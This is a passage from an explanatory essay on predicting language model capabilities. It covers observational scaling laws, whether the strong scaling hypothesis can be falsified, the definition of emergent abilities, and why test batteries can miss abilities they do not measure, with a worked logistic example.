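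The best method also depends on the data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* compares observational scaling laws with BenchPress, its own method for filling in missing scores. BenchPress did better on a public table in which 77% of the scores were missing, whereas Ruan and colleagues' data were nearly complete. But the paper describes observational scaling laws as better suited to predicting a stronger model's scores when only weaker models have been tested. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns regards the principal components behind these laws as a proxy for scale. He argues that they predict withheld tasks less well than his own model, although the difference was not statistically significant.

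### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

All these forecasts are about tasks chosen in advance. Many people also believe that larger models will acquire abilities that nobody has listed. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) ask whether any evidence could count against that belief. They begin by separating two claims.

The weak scaling hypothesis holds that a model's error on data withheld from training falls as a power of training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the idea that connects the two the compression hypothesis. It holds that a model that predicts unfamiliar text well cannot have memorised it, so it must have learned regularities in whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the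 next token well enough means understanding the reality behind it.

Researchers trained a language model on the moves of Othello games and found that it had built an internal representation of the board that affected its moves. But this result concerns one game with simple rules, and it does not show what a larger model trained on general text will learn.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis falsifiable but uninteresting. It would be false if error stopped falling as compute grew, but people care about error only because they suppose it is connected with ability. (Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that loss will eventually level off, so the test also needs a stated floor.) They consider the strong hypothesis interesting but not falsifiable, and call the appeal to unpredictable abilities "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". The hypothesis does not specify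 which abilities will emerge or when, so if the next model has no new abilities, a supporter can always expect them from a later one.

A supporter can reply with a prediction that could turn out to be false, naming the ability, the score and the amount of compute in advance. Ruan and colleagues came close to this when they published their formulas before testing them on new models, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register predictions in this way. A supporter could also make a falsifiable prediction about how many tasks a model will solve without naming them, for instance that a model with ten times the compute will solve at least five of the tasks on which every current model is at chance.

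Part of the problem is the definition of an emergent ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin follow Schaeffer and colleagues in treating unpredictability as one of its defining features, so an ability that someone successfully predicts is not emergent, and no correct forecast could support the strong hypothesis. Dropping unpredictability from the definition makes the hypothesis testable, but only for abilities that someone has thought of.

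Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that tests of language models are hard to justify. Psychologists can justify testing how well apes understand other minds because apes live by cooperating and competing, so the ability is useful to them. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that it is hard to find tests for machines that correlate well enough to suggest a common ability. The factor studies weaken this second point, since benchmark scores correlate strongly among language models, but they do not affect the first, because a correlation does not show whether the tests cover the abilities that matter.

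### Tasks that no battery covers

A test battery can predict success only on tasks that someone can place on its dimensions. In an observational scaling law, researchers estimate the weights β and the constant α from scores on the target task. They cannot do this if no model has attempted the task, however precisely the battery has measured the models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary logistic scaling laws, which researchers fit separately for each task. It instead trains one neural network on the results of many tasks, so that the network can predict results on a task left out of its training. ADeLe avoids this problem by rating the demands of sample items, but both methods still need someone to supply the new task.

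A deeper limit would remain even if forecasters had the right weights for everything the battery measures. Suppose success also depends on an ability, Z, that the battery leaves out:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βS + γZ + α)))

where γ is the weight of Z. If all existing models have the same level of Z, the term γZ is the same for all of them, and the fitting program simply absorbs it into the constant. The formula without Z then fits perfectly. Now suppose that βS + α predicts a score of 5% for a new model, but the model has more of Z, which adds 4 to the sum. It will actually score 73%. No analysis of the earlier models could have revealed the missing ability, because they did not differ in it.

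The best defense of test batteries is that new tasks are rarely new in every respect. Ruan and colleagues found that ordinary benchmarks predicted results well on an agentic task, which looks quite different from a set of exam questions. Zhou and colleagues' predictions for withheld benchmarks were also better than chance. If many future tasks combine familiar demands in new ways, a broad battery will cover much of what users want to do. But researchers had already turned all of these tasks into tests, and such tasks may be easier to place on existing dimensions than tasks nobody has thought of.

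Measures of scale have a different weakness. They do not need a list of abilities, but they also do not predict which abilities a larger model will gain. Suppose a new skill affects one token in 100,000, and a model that acquires it reduces its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. Its average loss falls by about 0.00005, far too little to notice on a scaling curve. The weak scaling hypothesis could therefore be exactly right whether or not the model acquired the skill. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a theory that language modelling consists of many separate subtasks, and that larger networks learn more of them. If so, a smooth fall in average loss could be the sum of many small jumps.

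The best argument for relying on scale is that a vague forecast can be right even when a specific diagnosis is wrong. GPT-3's developers looked to its design or training objective to explain its failure on Word in Context, but someone who just expected a bigger model to do better would have been right. Such a record gives developers a reason to look for new abilities after every large increase in compute, even without knowing what they will be. However, Wei and colleagues point out that some abilities may never emerge, particularly on tasks far removed from the training data. In 2021, compute alone could not have shown whether models would ever succeed at Word in Context.
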